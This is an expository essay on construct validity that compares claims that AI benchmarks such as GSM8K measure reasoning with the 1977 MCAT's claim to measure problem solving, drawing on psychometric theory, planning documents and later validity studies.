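# When a test may be said to measure reasoning: the 1977 MCAT and AI benchmarks

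## What it means for a test to measure an ability

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A result such as "the model answered 90% of these questions correctly" is a count that anyone with the answer key can check. Researchers often also say that the model reasons well. No answer key can confirm this, because it is a claim about an ability and covers questions that the benchmark does not contain. Examinations for people raise the same difficulty. For example, the Association of American Medical Colleges said that its revised Medical College Admission Test of 1977 evaluated problem-solving skills.

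The count cannot show whether the second statement is true, because a model can reach 90% in several ways. It may have worked out the answers. It may have recalled them because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Or the wording of the wrong options may have given away the right ones. Recall and give-away wording are rival explanations, meaning explanations other than the ability that could account for the same score. Finding out which explanation is right requires evidence other than the score.

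In psychology, a construct is an ability or trait, such as reasoning, anxiety or creativity, that cannot be observed directly and must be inferred from performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a given construct.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It divided each benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability it is said to measure), a task and a metric (the scoring rule). Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to the problems. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer is the same as the one in the key.

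An invented item in that style might read, "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Ana buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 48 − 15 = 33. Exact match scores only the final answer, so a model that writes 33 gets the point whether it multiplied and subtracted, reproduced a memorized answer, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. A model that sets the problem up correctly but makes an error in the last subtraction gets nothing.

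A task may also fail to isolate the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K's makers attributed the difficulty of their problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, and the makers gave their own model a calculator for it. A low score could therefore come from poor reading, poor reasoning or poor arithmetic. High scores are also open to doubt, because models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend that interpretation to "logical reasoning".

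Of the benchmarks reviewed, 18.5% were meant to measure reasoning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough because agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 papers was moderate (.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review covered conference papers, so it left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

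### Reliability, correlation and the kinds of evidence

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated or equivalent testing. A kitchen scale is reliable if it gives the same weight each time for the same bag of flour. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together along a straight line. An r of 1 means that both rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

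An invented example shows how a correlation, r, is calculated and why neither idea is enough. In September, a school measures the feet of five children, which are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 centimetres long. The following June, the same children, in the same order, read 40, 60, 50, 70 and 80 words correctly from a list. The averages are 20 centimetres and 60 words. Multiplying each child's distance from the first average by their distance from the second, then adding the products, gives 40 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 40 = 90. Squaring the distances and adding them up gives 10 for the feet and 1,000 for the words. The square root of 10 × 1,000 is 100, and 90 divided by 100 gives r = .90.

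Foot length is reliable here, since a second measurement would give almost the same figure, and it predicts reading nine months ahead better than many examinations predict later results. But it doesn't measure reading ability. It predicts reading because older children have longer feet and more years of school behind them. A school that wanted only a forecast might find that acceptable, but it would be wrong to report foot length as "reading ability", because a tall child who had never had a lesson would score well without being able to read.

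Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention a test called Interpretation of Data, which did measure reasoning skills. An analysis of its items showed that a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of an item's content, also strongly influenced the scores. Someone with a steady habit of this kind will show it again when they retake the test, so the habit can make the test more reliable while making it a worse measure of reasoning.

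The five children also illustrate range restriction, the lowering of a correlation when only part of the range of scores is observed. Without the children with the shortest and longest feet, r is .50. This affects any test used to select people, because the selectors see later results only for the people they admit.

There are several kinds of evidence about what a score means, described below for an imaginary algebra test. The criterion is the outcome outside the test that scores are meant to predict.

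| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content evidence | Whether the items represent the ability named and cover it adequately | Teachers compare the items with the syllabus and find every topic there in proportion. |
| Response-process evidence | How test takers or models arrive at their answers | Students think aloud during the test, and examiners hear them solving equations rather than recalling answers. |
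| Convergent evidence | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct | A second algebra test, by another author, ranks the students in nearly the same order. |
| Discriminant evidence | Whether scores agree less with measures of different constructs | The algebra scores correlate much less with vocabulary scores than with the second algebra test. |
| Predictive validity | How well scores forecast a criterion measured later | Students with high scores in September get high physics marks in June. |
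| Incremental validity | How much the score improves a prediction beyond what other information already gives | School grades and the algebra score together forecast physics marks better than grades alone. |

Unlike the other kinds of validity, predictive validity hardly depends on which ability a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may have no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. The claim that a model reasons, however, depends on whether the test measures reasoning.

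### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists disagree about what a tester must show before saying that a test measures a construct. Cronbach and Meehl's answer came out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what to investigate about a test before publishing it. Many traits have no outside standard; there is no perfect measure of anxiety, for example, to compare with a new anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. The tester works out which correlations the network predicts and checks whether they occur.

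In their hypothetical example, scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. The correlation needs no defence as a statement about sweating, but the claim that test X measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. The tester therefore looks for more evidence. Scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with a diagnosed anxiety state have the highest average of four groups. Correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against ambition. It is then reasonable to be confident that the test measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety can explain the correlations that were found and did not predict any that were absent.

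The network of claims that defines an ability must be stated clearly enough for other people to reject it. If one researcher means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid or invalid. Suppose a theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, here .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of .60 with a laboratory puzzle that does call on creativity gives .36 as a tentative lower bound. Creativity would then account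 for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that psychologists use the term construct validity widely but seldom follow the recommendation behind it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Validation may be easier for AI. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that it is easier to run many benchmarks on the same language model than to test the same people on many constructs. Deciding which nomological network to use is harder. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities in which reasoning correlates with working memory, but concedes that models' abilities may be structured differently. Some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmark is poor or the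 human theory does not fit models, and the correlations do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

A second account focuses on how people interpret and use scores rather than on the construct alone. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick wrote that "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such"; it belongs to the meaning people give the scores and the actions that follow. Content evidence, correlations, predictions and the social consequences of using the test all bear on a single judgment of validity. Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, as a set of arithmetic word problems does if it is labeled "reasoning". Or something irrelevant to the construct may affect the scores. In Messick's example of irrelevant easiness, some readers already know a reading-comprehension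 passage well, so their scores come out too high, as a model's do when a benchmark is contaminated.

Messick's account gives a tester much to do and little guidance on where to begin. Kane (1990), drawing on Messick's earlier work, had already addressed that problem in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. In Kane's approach, the tester first writes down every inference between the score and the final claim or decision. For GSM8K, the tester might go from the score on these items to the score on all problems of the kind, then to mathematical reasoning, then to reasoning in general, and finally to a decision to trust the model with a company's accounts. Each inference rests on assumptions, and the most doubtful assumptions should get the most evidence. The inferences and the evidence for them make up a validity argument. New word problems would test the first inference in this example,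 but no number of them would support the step from mathematical reasoning to reasoning in general. Kane worried that testers without such a plan would choose whatever evidence is easiest to collect and, at worst, treat one kind of it as sufficient.

A chain of assumptions can also omit an important one. Kane later gave the example of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noted that Kane had examined seven assumptions but had not asked whether a single total score should let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Freiesleben objects more broadly that the approach offers little help in working out what reasoning is.

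On the third account, given in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Foot length is therefore not a valid test of reading ability, despite the correlation of .90, because differences in reading ability do not make feet longer or shorter. This account matches what most people mean when they say that a thermometer measures temperature, but its standard is very hard to meet. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who trace the computations inside models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but as of March 2026 the results for an ability as broad as reasoning were still fragmentary. Freiesleben adds, in defence of correlations,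 that if a causal structure exists, systematic correlations will be among its observable effects, so a benchmark that lacks them has a validity problem on any account.

In much practical work, the choice between the accounts makes little difference. Suppose a model scores 90% on GSM8K and 60% on new problems of the same difficulty. Cronbach and Meehl would say that a prediction had failed, Kane that the first step in the argument from the score had failed, and Borsboom that differences in memory had helped produce the score. They would disagree about a benchmark whose correlations all come out as expected when nobody knows how the models arrive at their answers. Cronbach and Meehl would let the developer claim provisionally that it measures reasoning. Kane's answer would depend on how much the developer wanted to conclude from the score, and Borsboom would say that the developer had yet to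 show that the benchmark measures anything.

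## The 1977 MCAT and its claim to measure problem solving

Most applicants to American medical schools take the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) sponsors. In 1972 the AAMC committed itself to revising the test, and early in 1973 it hired the American College Testing Program (ACT) to help plan the revision. Cole, Ferguson and Munday (1973), in *A Plan for the Development of a Medical College Admissions Assessment Program*, defined problem solving for the AAMC and warned that no existing test of it was ready for national use. They also proposed that items labelled "reasoning and problem solving" count towards applicants' scores from the start.

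### The test in use since 1962

The version that they wanted to replace had four parts.

| Part | Items | Minutes | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Ability | 75 | 20 | 16 |
| Quantitative Ability | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| General Information | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Science | 86 | 60 | 42 |

The MCAT was originally meant to reduce the number of students who dropped out of medical school, particularly in the first two years, when they mostly took science courses. By 1973 this had become less pressing. Between 1962 and 1971 the number of applicants rose from 15,847 to 29,172 a year and the number of first-year students from 8,642 to 12,361, so the number of applicants per place rose from 1.8 to 2.4. More applicants could pass the courses than the schools had room for, and admissions committees wanted to know which of them would later do well with patients.

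During 1973 Cole and colleagues gathered complaints from deans, admissions staff, college advisers and medical students. Many disliked the Science test because too many items required applicants to recall detailed facts. They wanted items that required applicants to apply a scientific principle to a new situation. Users agreed most widely that General Information, which covered subjects such as the arts and music, favoured applicants from one kind of cultural background and was not useful.

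Committees also read too much into small differences on the score scale, which ran from 200 to 800. The standard error of measurement is the typical amount by which chance shifts a person's score. It equals the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) times the square root of 1 minus the reliability. Cole and colleagues used a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of .91, which gives 100 × √.09 = 30 points. An applicant with 620 and another with 600 might therefore change places if they took the test again. Cole and colleagues argued that a coarser scale would stop committees from treating such gaps as real.

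For years, the committees that used MCAT scores had very little published information on the test's reliability or validity. In the AAMC's *Position Papers* (1973), prepared for the planning meetings, Woodrow Morris, an associate dean of medicine at the University of Iowa, complained that the first MCAT handbook had appeared only in the early 1960s, although the test had begun in the late 1940s.

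Morris reported that many medical schools' student affairs officers now wanted a measure of "something called 'problem-solving ability'", and reminded readers that the AAMC had tried something similar before. In 1956 it had begun looking for ways to make the MCAT more effective, and a panel of medical educators had named seven intellectual qualities that a future physician needs. One was the ability to select what is relevant to a problem from a mass of learned material. Educational Testing Service (ETS) used the list to write eleven kinds of experimental test and gave them to five or six thousand students who took the MCAT in the autumn of 1958.

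Two of the tests looked especially promising. "Directed Memory" partly concerned the ability to scan material for the parts needed to answer a specific problem, and its results were inconclusive. "Critical Reading" was meant to show whether candidates tended to read critically, rather than whether they could, and its results raised more questions than they answered. As far as Morris could determine, the work produced no new format. Morris concluded that the success of any such test would depend largely on the criterion.

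Nat Smith, an associate dean at the University of Illinois, proposed a way to make that check in another of the papers the AAMC collected. Applicants would take short experimental tests of problem solving in a field they already knew, such as biology, chemistry or psychology. Schools could then admit some applicants who did well on these tests but scored a little below the top on the MCAT, and see whether they performed as well with patients as their classmates did. This would have tested directly whether committees could learn anything from the new scores that they couldn't learn from the old ones. But Smith urged the AAMC to introduce new measures without preliminary trials, partly because of "some faith in their utility".

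### The definition of problem solving in the 1973 plan

ACT's plan was a recommendation, and Cole and colleagues stated that it did not represent the AAMC's final decisions or policy. They wrote that they had combined what people said at the meetings with their own professional judgment. A national task force met from 26 to 28 September 1973 to agree on guidelines, and ACT sent the AAMC the finished plan on 18 October.

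They defined problem solving as the ability to carry out a series of steps successfully, whether with patients or in research:

1. Collect data that help to identify the problem.
2. Analyse each piece of data in relation to the whole problem.
3. Combine the relevant data and draw conclusions.
4. Decide on a course of action.

The first step makes this definition demanding. A physician whose patient has a fever and yellowish skin has to choose which questions to ask and which laboratory tests to order, and a poor choice can spoil everything that follows. A multiple-choice question normally supplies the relevant facts, so it leaves this step out.

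Cole and colleagues found broad agreement that problem solving was important, but "no clear view of what a problem solving test should look like". They considered several methods published over the previous decade and judged that none was ready for immediate use in a national admission test. In one, the student decided which pieces of information to uncover, and the examiner looked at the route taken as well as the result. This comes close to the definition, but they thought it would need experiments before it could be used with applicants nationally. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests medical students and doctors, had a different method, but it was complex and assumed considerable medical knowledge.

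Their Recommendation 4.5 was therefore to try out a problem-solving test in an experimental unit attached to the main examination. The AAMC would add such a test to the main examination only "once a satisfactory and validated form is found". Eight specialists, some of them teachers of clinical medicine, would advise on the unit's design. Meanwhile, researchers would develop measures of medical students' clinical performance, which were needed to validate the unit. Cole and colleagues described the relationship between problem-solving skills and a physician's work as "intuitive", and they wanted to use the unit to find out how strong it was.

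They scheduled the unit, an experimental test of problem solving, for October 1976, five months after the planned first use of the new MCAT. Even if everything had gone to plan, the new MCAT would have been in use before any applicant tried the unit.

### Problem solving in the scored tests

On the same page as Recommendation 4.5, Cole and colleagues recommended a new quantitative test "concerned with the abilities in data interpretation, reasoning, and problem solving". This test would count from the start. It was one of five scored tests, and they proposed what share of each test's items should go to each skill.

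| Proposed test | Items | Skills and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Reading | 75 | Comprehension 40%, analysis 60% |
| Quantitative Analysis | 50 | Translation 30%, interpretation 30%, reasoning and problem solving 40% |
| Biology, Chemistry, Physics | 50 each | Application 45%, analysis 45%, synthesis 10% |

"Translation" meant reading information off a graph or chart, and "interpretation" meant recognizing trends and drawing inferences from it. The remaining 40% of the quantitative test, or 20 items, covered three abilities: understanding "a stated problem", choosing the concepts and procedures for a strategy, and using quantitative skills to solve the problem. Solving an algebra problem is problem solving in the everyday sense, so the label is fair in that sense. But because the problem is already stated, the test omits the first step of the planners' own definition, and a correct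 calculation need not involve the last step, deciding what to do. Messick would say that such a test leaves out important parts of the construct.

The 20 items labeled problem solving were also only about 7% of the 275 items in the five tests, and applicants would receive only one score for the whole quantitative test. An applicant who answered all 30 translation and interpretation items correctly and guessed on the 20 problem-solving items, which had four options each, would get five of those 20 right on average. That would give a score of 35 out of 50, or 70%, without solving any of the problems. A committee could not tell from that score whether the applicant had guessed on every problem or had solved most of them and misread some of the graphs.

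Cole and colleagues proposed the same three skill categories for biology, chemistry and physics, and described them as "related to the process of scientific reasoning and problem solving". Application meant using a principle in a specific situation, including an unfamiliar one. Analysis included finding unstated assumptions in a report of an experiment. Synthesis meant combining new information with known principles to reach a generalization or a hypothesis. None of the categories consisted of remembering facts, so the proposal was a serious answer to the complaint about factual recall.

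The category a test plan assigns to an item does not determine how an applicant answers it, however. Cole and colleagues noted that biology courses at two colleges might emphasize quite different topics. An item that puts a principle in a setting unfamiliar to one applicant may therefore repeat a classroom exercise for another, who can answer it from memory. They also noted that one of their proposed formats, in which applicants match principles to phrases, could test either simple knowledge or application, depending on which phrases the item writers chose.

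The three science tests were also meant to show how well an applicant had prepared in each subject. The planners reasoned that because all three tests called on the same skills, differences between the scores would reflect preparation. They would conclude that someone who did very well in chemistry and physics but very poorly in biology was probably well prepared in the first two subjects and not in the third. That is sensible, but if preparation can raise or lower a score while the skills stay the same, one cannot tell from a high science score how much of it is due to problem-solving skills.

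### A sample question from the plan

Cole and colleagues illustrated their proposals with sample questions and labelled each with a skill. One set accompanies a reading-test passage about colligative properties, which depend on how many particles a solution contains. The passage gives the boiling point and the freezing point as examples and explains that adding a substance to a liquid lowers its freezing point. One question asks which everyday practice uses a colligative property. The correct answer is scattering salt on icy pavement, and the other options are removing oil-based paint with acetone, cooking food in vegetable oil, and none of these.

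The question is labeled "Analysis", which for the reading test meant treating a passage as a set of related ideas. The planners called this "a rather high level of understanding". An applicant can answer the question this way. The passage says that a dissolved substance lowers the freezing point. Salt dissolves in water, so salted ice will melt at a temperature that would leave plain ice frozen. Neither paint removal nor frying depends on a change in a freezing or boiling point.

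Applicants can reach the answer more quickly in at least two other ways. Many will have learned in a chemistry course that salt melts ice because it lowers the freezing point of water, and they can answer without reading the passage. Others may choose the right option because the passage mentions freezing and only that option mentions ice. Both groups get the same mark as an applicant who reasons from the passage, but the label describes only that applicant. The planners had specified that the passages would contain all the information needed to answer the questions, which protects applicants who lack outside knowledge but doesn't stop others from using theirs.

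Recall helps much less with another question on the same passage. The applicant has to work out the ratio between the boiling-point rises of two solutions. The first is one mole of cane sugar (a mole is a standard quantity of particles) in 500 grams of water, and the second is a half-mole solution of fructose, another sugar. The passage gives the rise as .51 °C for each mole per 1,000 grams of water. One mole in 500 grams is the same concentration as two moles in 1,000 grams, so the first solution's boiling point rises by 2 × .51 = 1.02 °C. The second's rises by .5 × .51 = .255 °C, and the ratio is 4. Someone who remembers the formula still has to adjust for the smaller amount of water. Both questions would still have counted equally towards a single reading score.

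The statistics planned for the trial runs would not have separated the two kinds of question. Cole and colleagues proposed to calculate how difficult each item was and how well it distinguished stronger applicants from weaker ones, and to count how many people chose each option, skipped the item or ran out of time. These figures are useful for finding ambiguous wording. But an applicant who knows a lot of chemistry will tend to do well on the rest of the examination too, so an item that rewards recall can have excellent figures on every measure. Researchers would have had to give some applicants the question about the salt without the passage to find out how many already knew the answer.

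### The validity data planned before launch

The planners did ask for evidence. In Recommendation 4.8, Cole and colleagues told the AAMC to provide technical support for the new tests before using them, and in Recommendation 4.13 they asked for continuing analysis and regularly updated handbooks. The first handbook was to be ready before the first national administration, with figures on reliability and "several types of validity". This was a considerable improvement on the old MCAT, whose users had waited more than ten years for a handbook.

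To obtain the figures, they proposed to recruit as many as ten medical schools and give the new tests to their first-year students in September 1975, soon after the students arrived. Three studies would use the results:

- Researchers would correlate the new scores with the old MCAT scores that the same students already had.
- They would estimate the reliability of each new test from how consistently students answered its items.
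- They would compare the new scores with the students' performance in their first term, which would end by late January 1976.

Only the last of these uses a criterion outside the tests, and it could not have shown that the tests measured problem solving. First-term students were taking science courses. An applicant who remembers a lot of chemistry is likely to do well both on a chemistry test and in a biochemistry course, and so is an applicant who reasons well about chemistry. If the scores had correlated .50 with first-term grades, committees could have used them to predict grades, but either memory or reasoning could have explained the correlation. Foot length similarly predicts reading without measuring it. The sample also included only people whom the schools had already admitted, and this range restriction would probably have lowered the correlation.

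Performance with patients would have been a better criterion, and it was what many users of the MCAT said they cared about. But medical students do most of their clinical work in the later years of the course, so students tested in September 1975 could not have supplied clinical results in time for a launch in May 1976. Kane's worry about testers who collect whatever evidence is easiest to get applies here, although the planners had little choice given the schedule.

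The rest of the schedule was also tight. Cole and colleagues wrote that they would have preferred about three years to develop two versions of the tests, but that meeting the target date meant finishing in about two years, with "an extraordinary effort on the part of the developer". The item writers would have seven and a half months. Trial runs of the items would take place alongside the old MCAT in May and October 1975, and revisions would continue until late November. The students in the validity study would therefore have taken the new tests before the second trial run and the final revision, and to that extent the validity figures in the handbook would have been based on a draft.

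They also wrote about this research as though they already knew the result. Its purpose was to give medical schools "further evidence as to why they should place confidence in" the tests. A study with that purpose may still be honest and competent, but its designers have less reason to look for rival explanations. They did include the question of what each part measures, and a discussion of possible misuse, in their outline for a fuller handbook. They expected that handbook in 1978, two years after the first applicants would have received scores.

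The test's developers relied on content evidence from the beginning. They called the new tests "content-justified", meaning that the case for them rested mainly on the importance of the material. Four panels of ten people, drawn from medical schools and undergraduate colleges, would settle the specifications and review every item. This is a reasonable way to decide which biology topics a medical student needs, but it is weaker support for a claim about a mental process, because panel members can see what reasoning an item invites but not what reasoning applicants use. Cole and colleagues conceded something similar about the reading test. They wrote that its content would ideally come from a careful analysis of the reading that medical work requires, but that for the time being they would start from the consensus at the meetings.

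### The test launched in 1977

The AAMC introduced the new test in 1977, a year later than planned. It gave six scores: Biology, Chemistry, Physics, Science Problem Solving, Quantitative Skills and Reading Skills (Bills, VanHouten and colleagues, 2015, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*). Each score ran from 1 to 15, an even coarser scale than the planners had suggested.

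| Test used from 1962 | ACT's proposal of 1973 | Test used from 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal Ability | Analytical Reading | Reading Skills |
| Quantitative Ability | Quantitative Analysis | Quantitative Skills |
| Science | Biology, Chemistry and Physics | Biology, Chemistry and Physics |
| General Information | None | None |
| None | Problem solving, as an experimental unit only | Science Problem Solving |

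The new test follows the plan closely except in the last row. Cole and colleagues had proposed five scores, with a possible sixth combining the three sciences. They wanted to keep any separate test of problem solving out of the scored examination until someone had validated it, but four years later applicants received a score in science problem solving. The test panels were allowed to change the specifications, so the AAMC may have built the new part from the "application" and "analysis" items in the planned science tests. It may equally have found a format that it considered good enough. The plan predates the decision, so it cannot show which happened.

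Accounts differ on the name of the new part. Some call it "science problems", which describes the items and needs no justification. Others call it "science problem solving", which names an ability and is therefore a claim about how the applicant thinks. A committee that saw the second name next to a score of 12 would naturally take the score as a measure of that ability.

According to later accounts, the AAMC wanted the new test as a whole to show how well applicants gathered and analysed information and worked out how things were related, along with "other problem-solving skills". The list resembles the 1973 definition, which ran from collecting data to analysing and synthesising it, but leaves out deciding what to do. If the information was already in the test booklet, "information gathering" must also have changed its meaning, from finding out what one needs to know, as in 1973, to locating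 it on the page.

Test developers can say that they intend a test to evaluate problem solving without having evidence that it does, but saying that it does evaluate problem solving is a claim about the scores. Readers can easily confuse the two statements, particularly when they come from the organization that issues the scores.

It is unclear whether the experimental unit ever ran. It cannot have run as part of the new MCAT in October 1976, because the new MCAT was not yet in use. If the AAMC tried it later, the results did not end the search for a test. At the association's conference in November 1977, according to the programme in its *Annual Meeting and Annual Report 1977* (1977), researchers presented papers on how to measure clinical problem solving and on whether simulated patient problems were reliable and valid measures of it. The titles concern people already studying or practising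 medicine, whose problem solving should have been easier to measure than that of applicants. Others continued to work on tests for applicants. Frederiksen, Ward and colleagues (1981), in *Development of Methods for Selection and Evaluation in Undergraduate Medical Education*, set out to develop and validate measures of diagnostic problem solving that schools might use to select students. Vu (1983), in *Incremental validity of the Medical Reasoning Aptitude Test (MRAT)*, examined a separate admission test of clinical problem solving. None of this proves that the 1977 test failed to measure the ability, but researchers evidently did not think it had made other tests unnecessary.

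It is also unclear what validity data the AAMC published at launch. Some of the raw data existed. *A factor comparison of old and new MCAT scales* (Jones and Thomae-Forgues, 1981) used scores from 1,484 people who had taken both the old and new tests during 1976–77. The planners had wanted to complete this kind of comparison before launch, but the analysis appeared four years after the test did. Any validity figures that admissions committees received in 1977 would have been in the AAMC's manuals for the new test, and the 1973 plan shows only what the planners hoped those manuals would contain.

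### The statement that no research supported the claim

The best-known criticism of the AAMC's claim is a single sentence in a popular online history of the MCAT. It quotes the phrase about information gathering and adds that no research supported the claim, but gives no reference for either part. Its most likely source is William McGaghie's 2002 history of the test, *Assessing Readiness for Medical Education*, which later writers often consult on the purposes of each version.

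Bills and colleagues are among those writers, but they do not repeat the criticism. Citing McGaghie, they say that the 1977 changes were meant to better predict applicants' future clinical abilities and to give less weight to subjects outside science. Their account supports the description of what the AAMC was trying to do, but it does not address the claim that the AAMC had no evidence.

The statement can also be read in several ways. On the strongest reading, nobody had done any validity research on the new test by 1977. That would be surprising, because ACT had scheduled so much of it, but the schedule had already slipped by a year and the studies may have been delayed too. On a weaker reading, research existed but dealt with something other than problem solving, such as reliability or first-term grades. The AAMC could then have published a respectable handbook full of correlations and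 still had no support for its claim about problem solving.

The weaker reading fits the documents from 1973 much better. When Cole and colleagues finished their plan, they knew of no test of problem solving that they considered fit for national use. None of the three studies they proposed for the period before launch could have distinguished problem solving from a good knowledge of science. Only the experimental unit was designed to examine the ability directly, and they had scheduled it for after the launch. One would need the AAMC's manuals from 1977 to say that it had no relevant research at all that year.

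## What later studies of the 1977 MCAT showed

Medical schools used the 1977 MCAT until 1991, so researchers had years to gather the evidence that the AAMC had lacked at launch. If the science problem-solving score measured a separate ability, it should have shown a different pattern from the biology, chemistry and physics scores and correlated with other measures of problem solving. One might also have expected it to predict how well students later dealt with patients.

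### Factor analysis of the old and new tests

Factor analysis shows which scores rise and fall together. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. Suppose that chemistry and physics scores correlate .70, vocabulary and reading scores also correlate .70, and every other pair correlates only .20. Two factors would account for this pattern, one for each pair. Researchers name the factors themselves, so with the same numbers, one might call the chemistry and physics factor "scientific reasoning" and another might call it "science knowledge".

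Jones and Thomae-Forgues applied the method to the 1,484 people who had taken both versions of the MCAT, and extracted three factors.

| Factor | Scores that shared it |
|---|---|
| General science-quantitative | Scores from both the old and the new test |
| Verbal ability | Mainly Verbal Ability and General Information, from the old test |
| Interpretation skills | The two skills scores of the new test, reading and quantitative |

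None of these is a problem-solving factor. The interpretation factor belonged to the reading and quantitative scores, so the science problem-solving score most likely falls under the general science factor, with the tests of subject knowledge.

This counts against the AAMC's claim but does not refute it, because an ability can appear as a common factor only if at least two scores measure it. An ability measured by only one score would show up as "specific variance", which Jones and Thomae-Forgues also estimated. This is the part of a score's variation that is neither due to chance nor shared with other scores. If a score's reliability is 85%, meaning that 85% of its variation is not due to chance, and the common factors account for 65%, then the specific variance is 20%. Among the new scores, Jones and Thomae-Forgues singled out Biology and Physics, but not science problem solving, as measuring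 something distinct, which they took to be knowledge of the discipline. They also concluded that the old Quantitative Ability test had measured skills that the new examination left out, so the revised test may have stopped measuring one ability without adding another.

The way the AAMC scored the test may have hidden a separate problem-solving ability. It is unclear whether an applicant's answer to a chemistry problem counted towards the chemistry score as well as the problem-solving score. If it did, the two scores would correlate partly because they contained the same answers. Suppose that applicants' totals on the chemistry problems have a standard deviation of 3, their totals on the other chemistry items have a standard deviation of 4, and the two totals are uncorrelated. The combined score then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a correlation of 3/5 = .60 with the total on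 the problems. Someone unaware of the double counting would wrongly conclude from the .60 that solving chemistry problems and knowing chemistry are related.

### Comparisons with other tests of problem solving

A separate test of problem solving would have provided more direct evidence, and Frederiksen and colleagues built several. Their criterion tests were written simulations of medical diagnosis. Three required examinees to think of ideas unaided, and three used an expanded multiple-choice format. For selecting students, they wrote similar problems with no medical content and added existing tests of the mental abilities and personality traits they thought were involved in solving such problems. They gave all the tests to 122 fourth-year medical students, the selection problems and existing tests to 97 first-year students, and only the diagnostic problems to 30 advanced residents (doctors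 in specialist training).

They also collected MCAT scores from student records, so they could have checked whether applicants with high science problem-solving scores later did well on the diagnostic problems. They report no such comparison in their summary of the study.

Frederiksen (1982), in *Construct Validity and Construct Similarity*, explained how to make a criterion test. The tester begins with a theory of the ability, then builds a realistic test that is too slow or expensive for routine use. To find out whether a quicker or cheaper test measures the same construct, the tester compares how the two tests correlate with measures of the mental processes involved. If, for example, scores on realistic diagnostic problems correlate .45 with a measure of thinking up hypotheses and .25 with a test of factual knowledge, but a multiple-choice test correlates .10 with hypotheses and .55 with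 knowledge, the multiple-choice test is measuring something else, even if the two tests correlate fairly well with each other. With the MCAT, by contrast, the AAMC introduced the score first and researchers looked for a criterion test afterwards.

The criterion tests then available also had problems. Many medical educators used patient management problems, written exercises that simulate an encounter with a patient, and assumed that these measured problem solving as well as knowledge. Norcini (1985) reported that scores on these exercises generally correlated between .2 and .5 with multiple-choice scores. Researchers concluded that the two formats measured different things, but it was unclear what the exercises measured besides knowledge. A low correlation with a knowledge test is discriminant evidence, but erratic scoring would also produce a low correlation.

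There was also some doubt about whether a general skill of clinical problem solving existed. *Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (1981) compared students at several stages of training with a group of doctors. More advanced students reached better diagnoses and managed patients better, but most measures of how they worked through a problem hardly differed between entry to medical school and practice. The one process measure that rose with both training and success concerned the content of the students' hypotheses, which suggests that they improved mainly because they knew more medicine. Because the study compared stages of training, it does not rule out differences in skill between applicants of equal knowledge. But if medical knowledge accounts for most success with clinical problems, a test of people who have not yet studied medicine can measure little of what the AAMC was looking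 for.

### Prediction of later performance

Most research on the 1977 MCAT dealt with prediction, which is what admissions offices needed. The University of California, Irvine, for example, had long used the old MCAT in an index to predict applicants' performance. *The new MCAT and medical student performance* (McGuire, 1980) reports that the school had to revise the index when the test changed.

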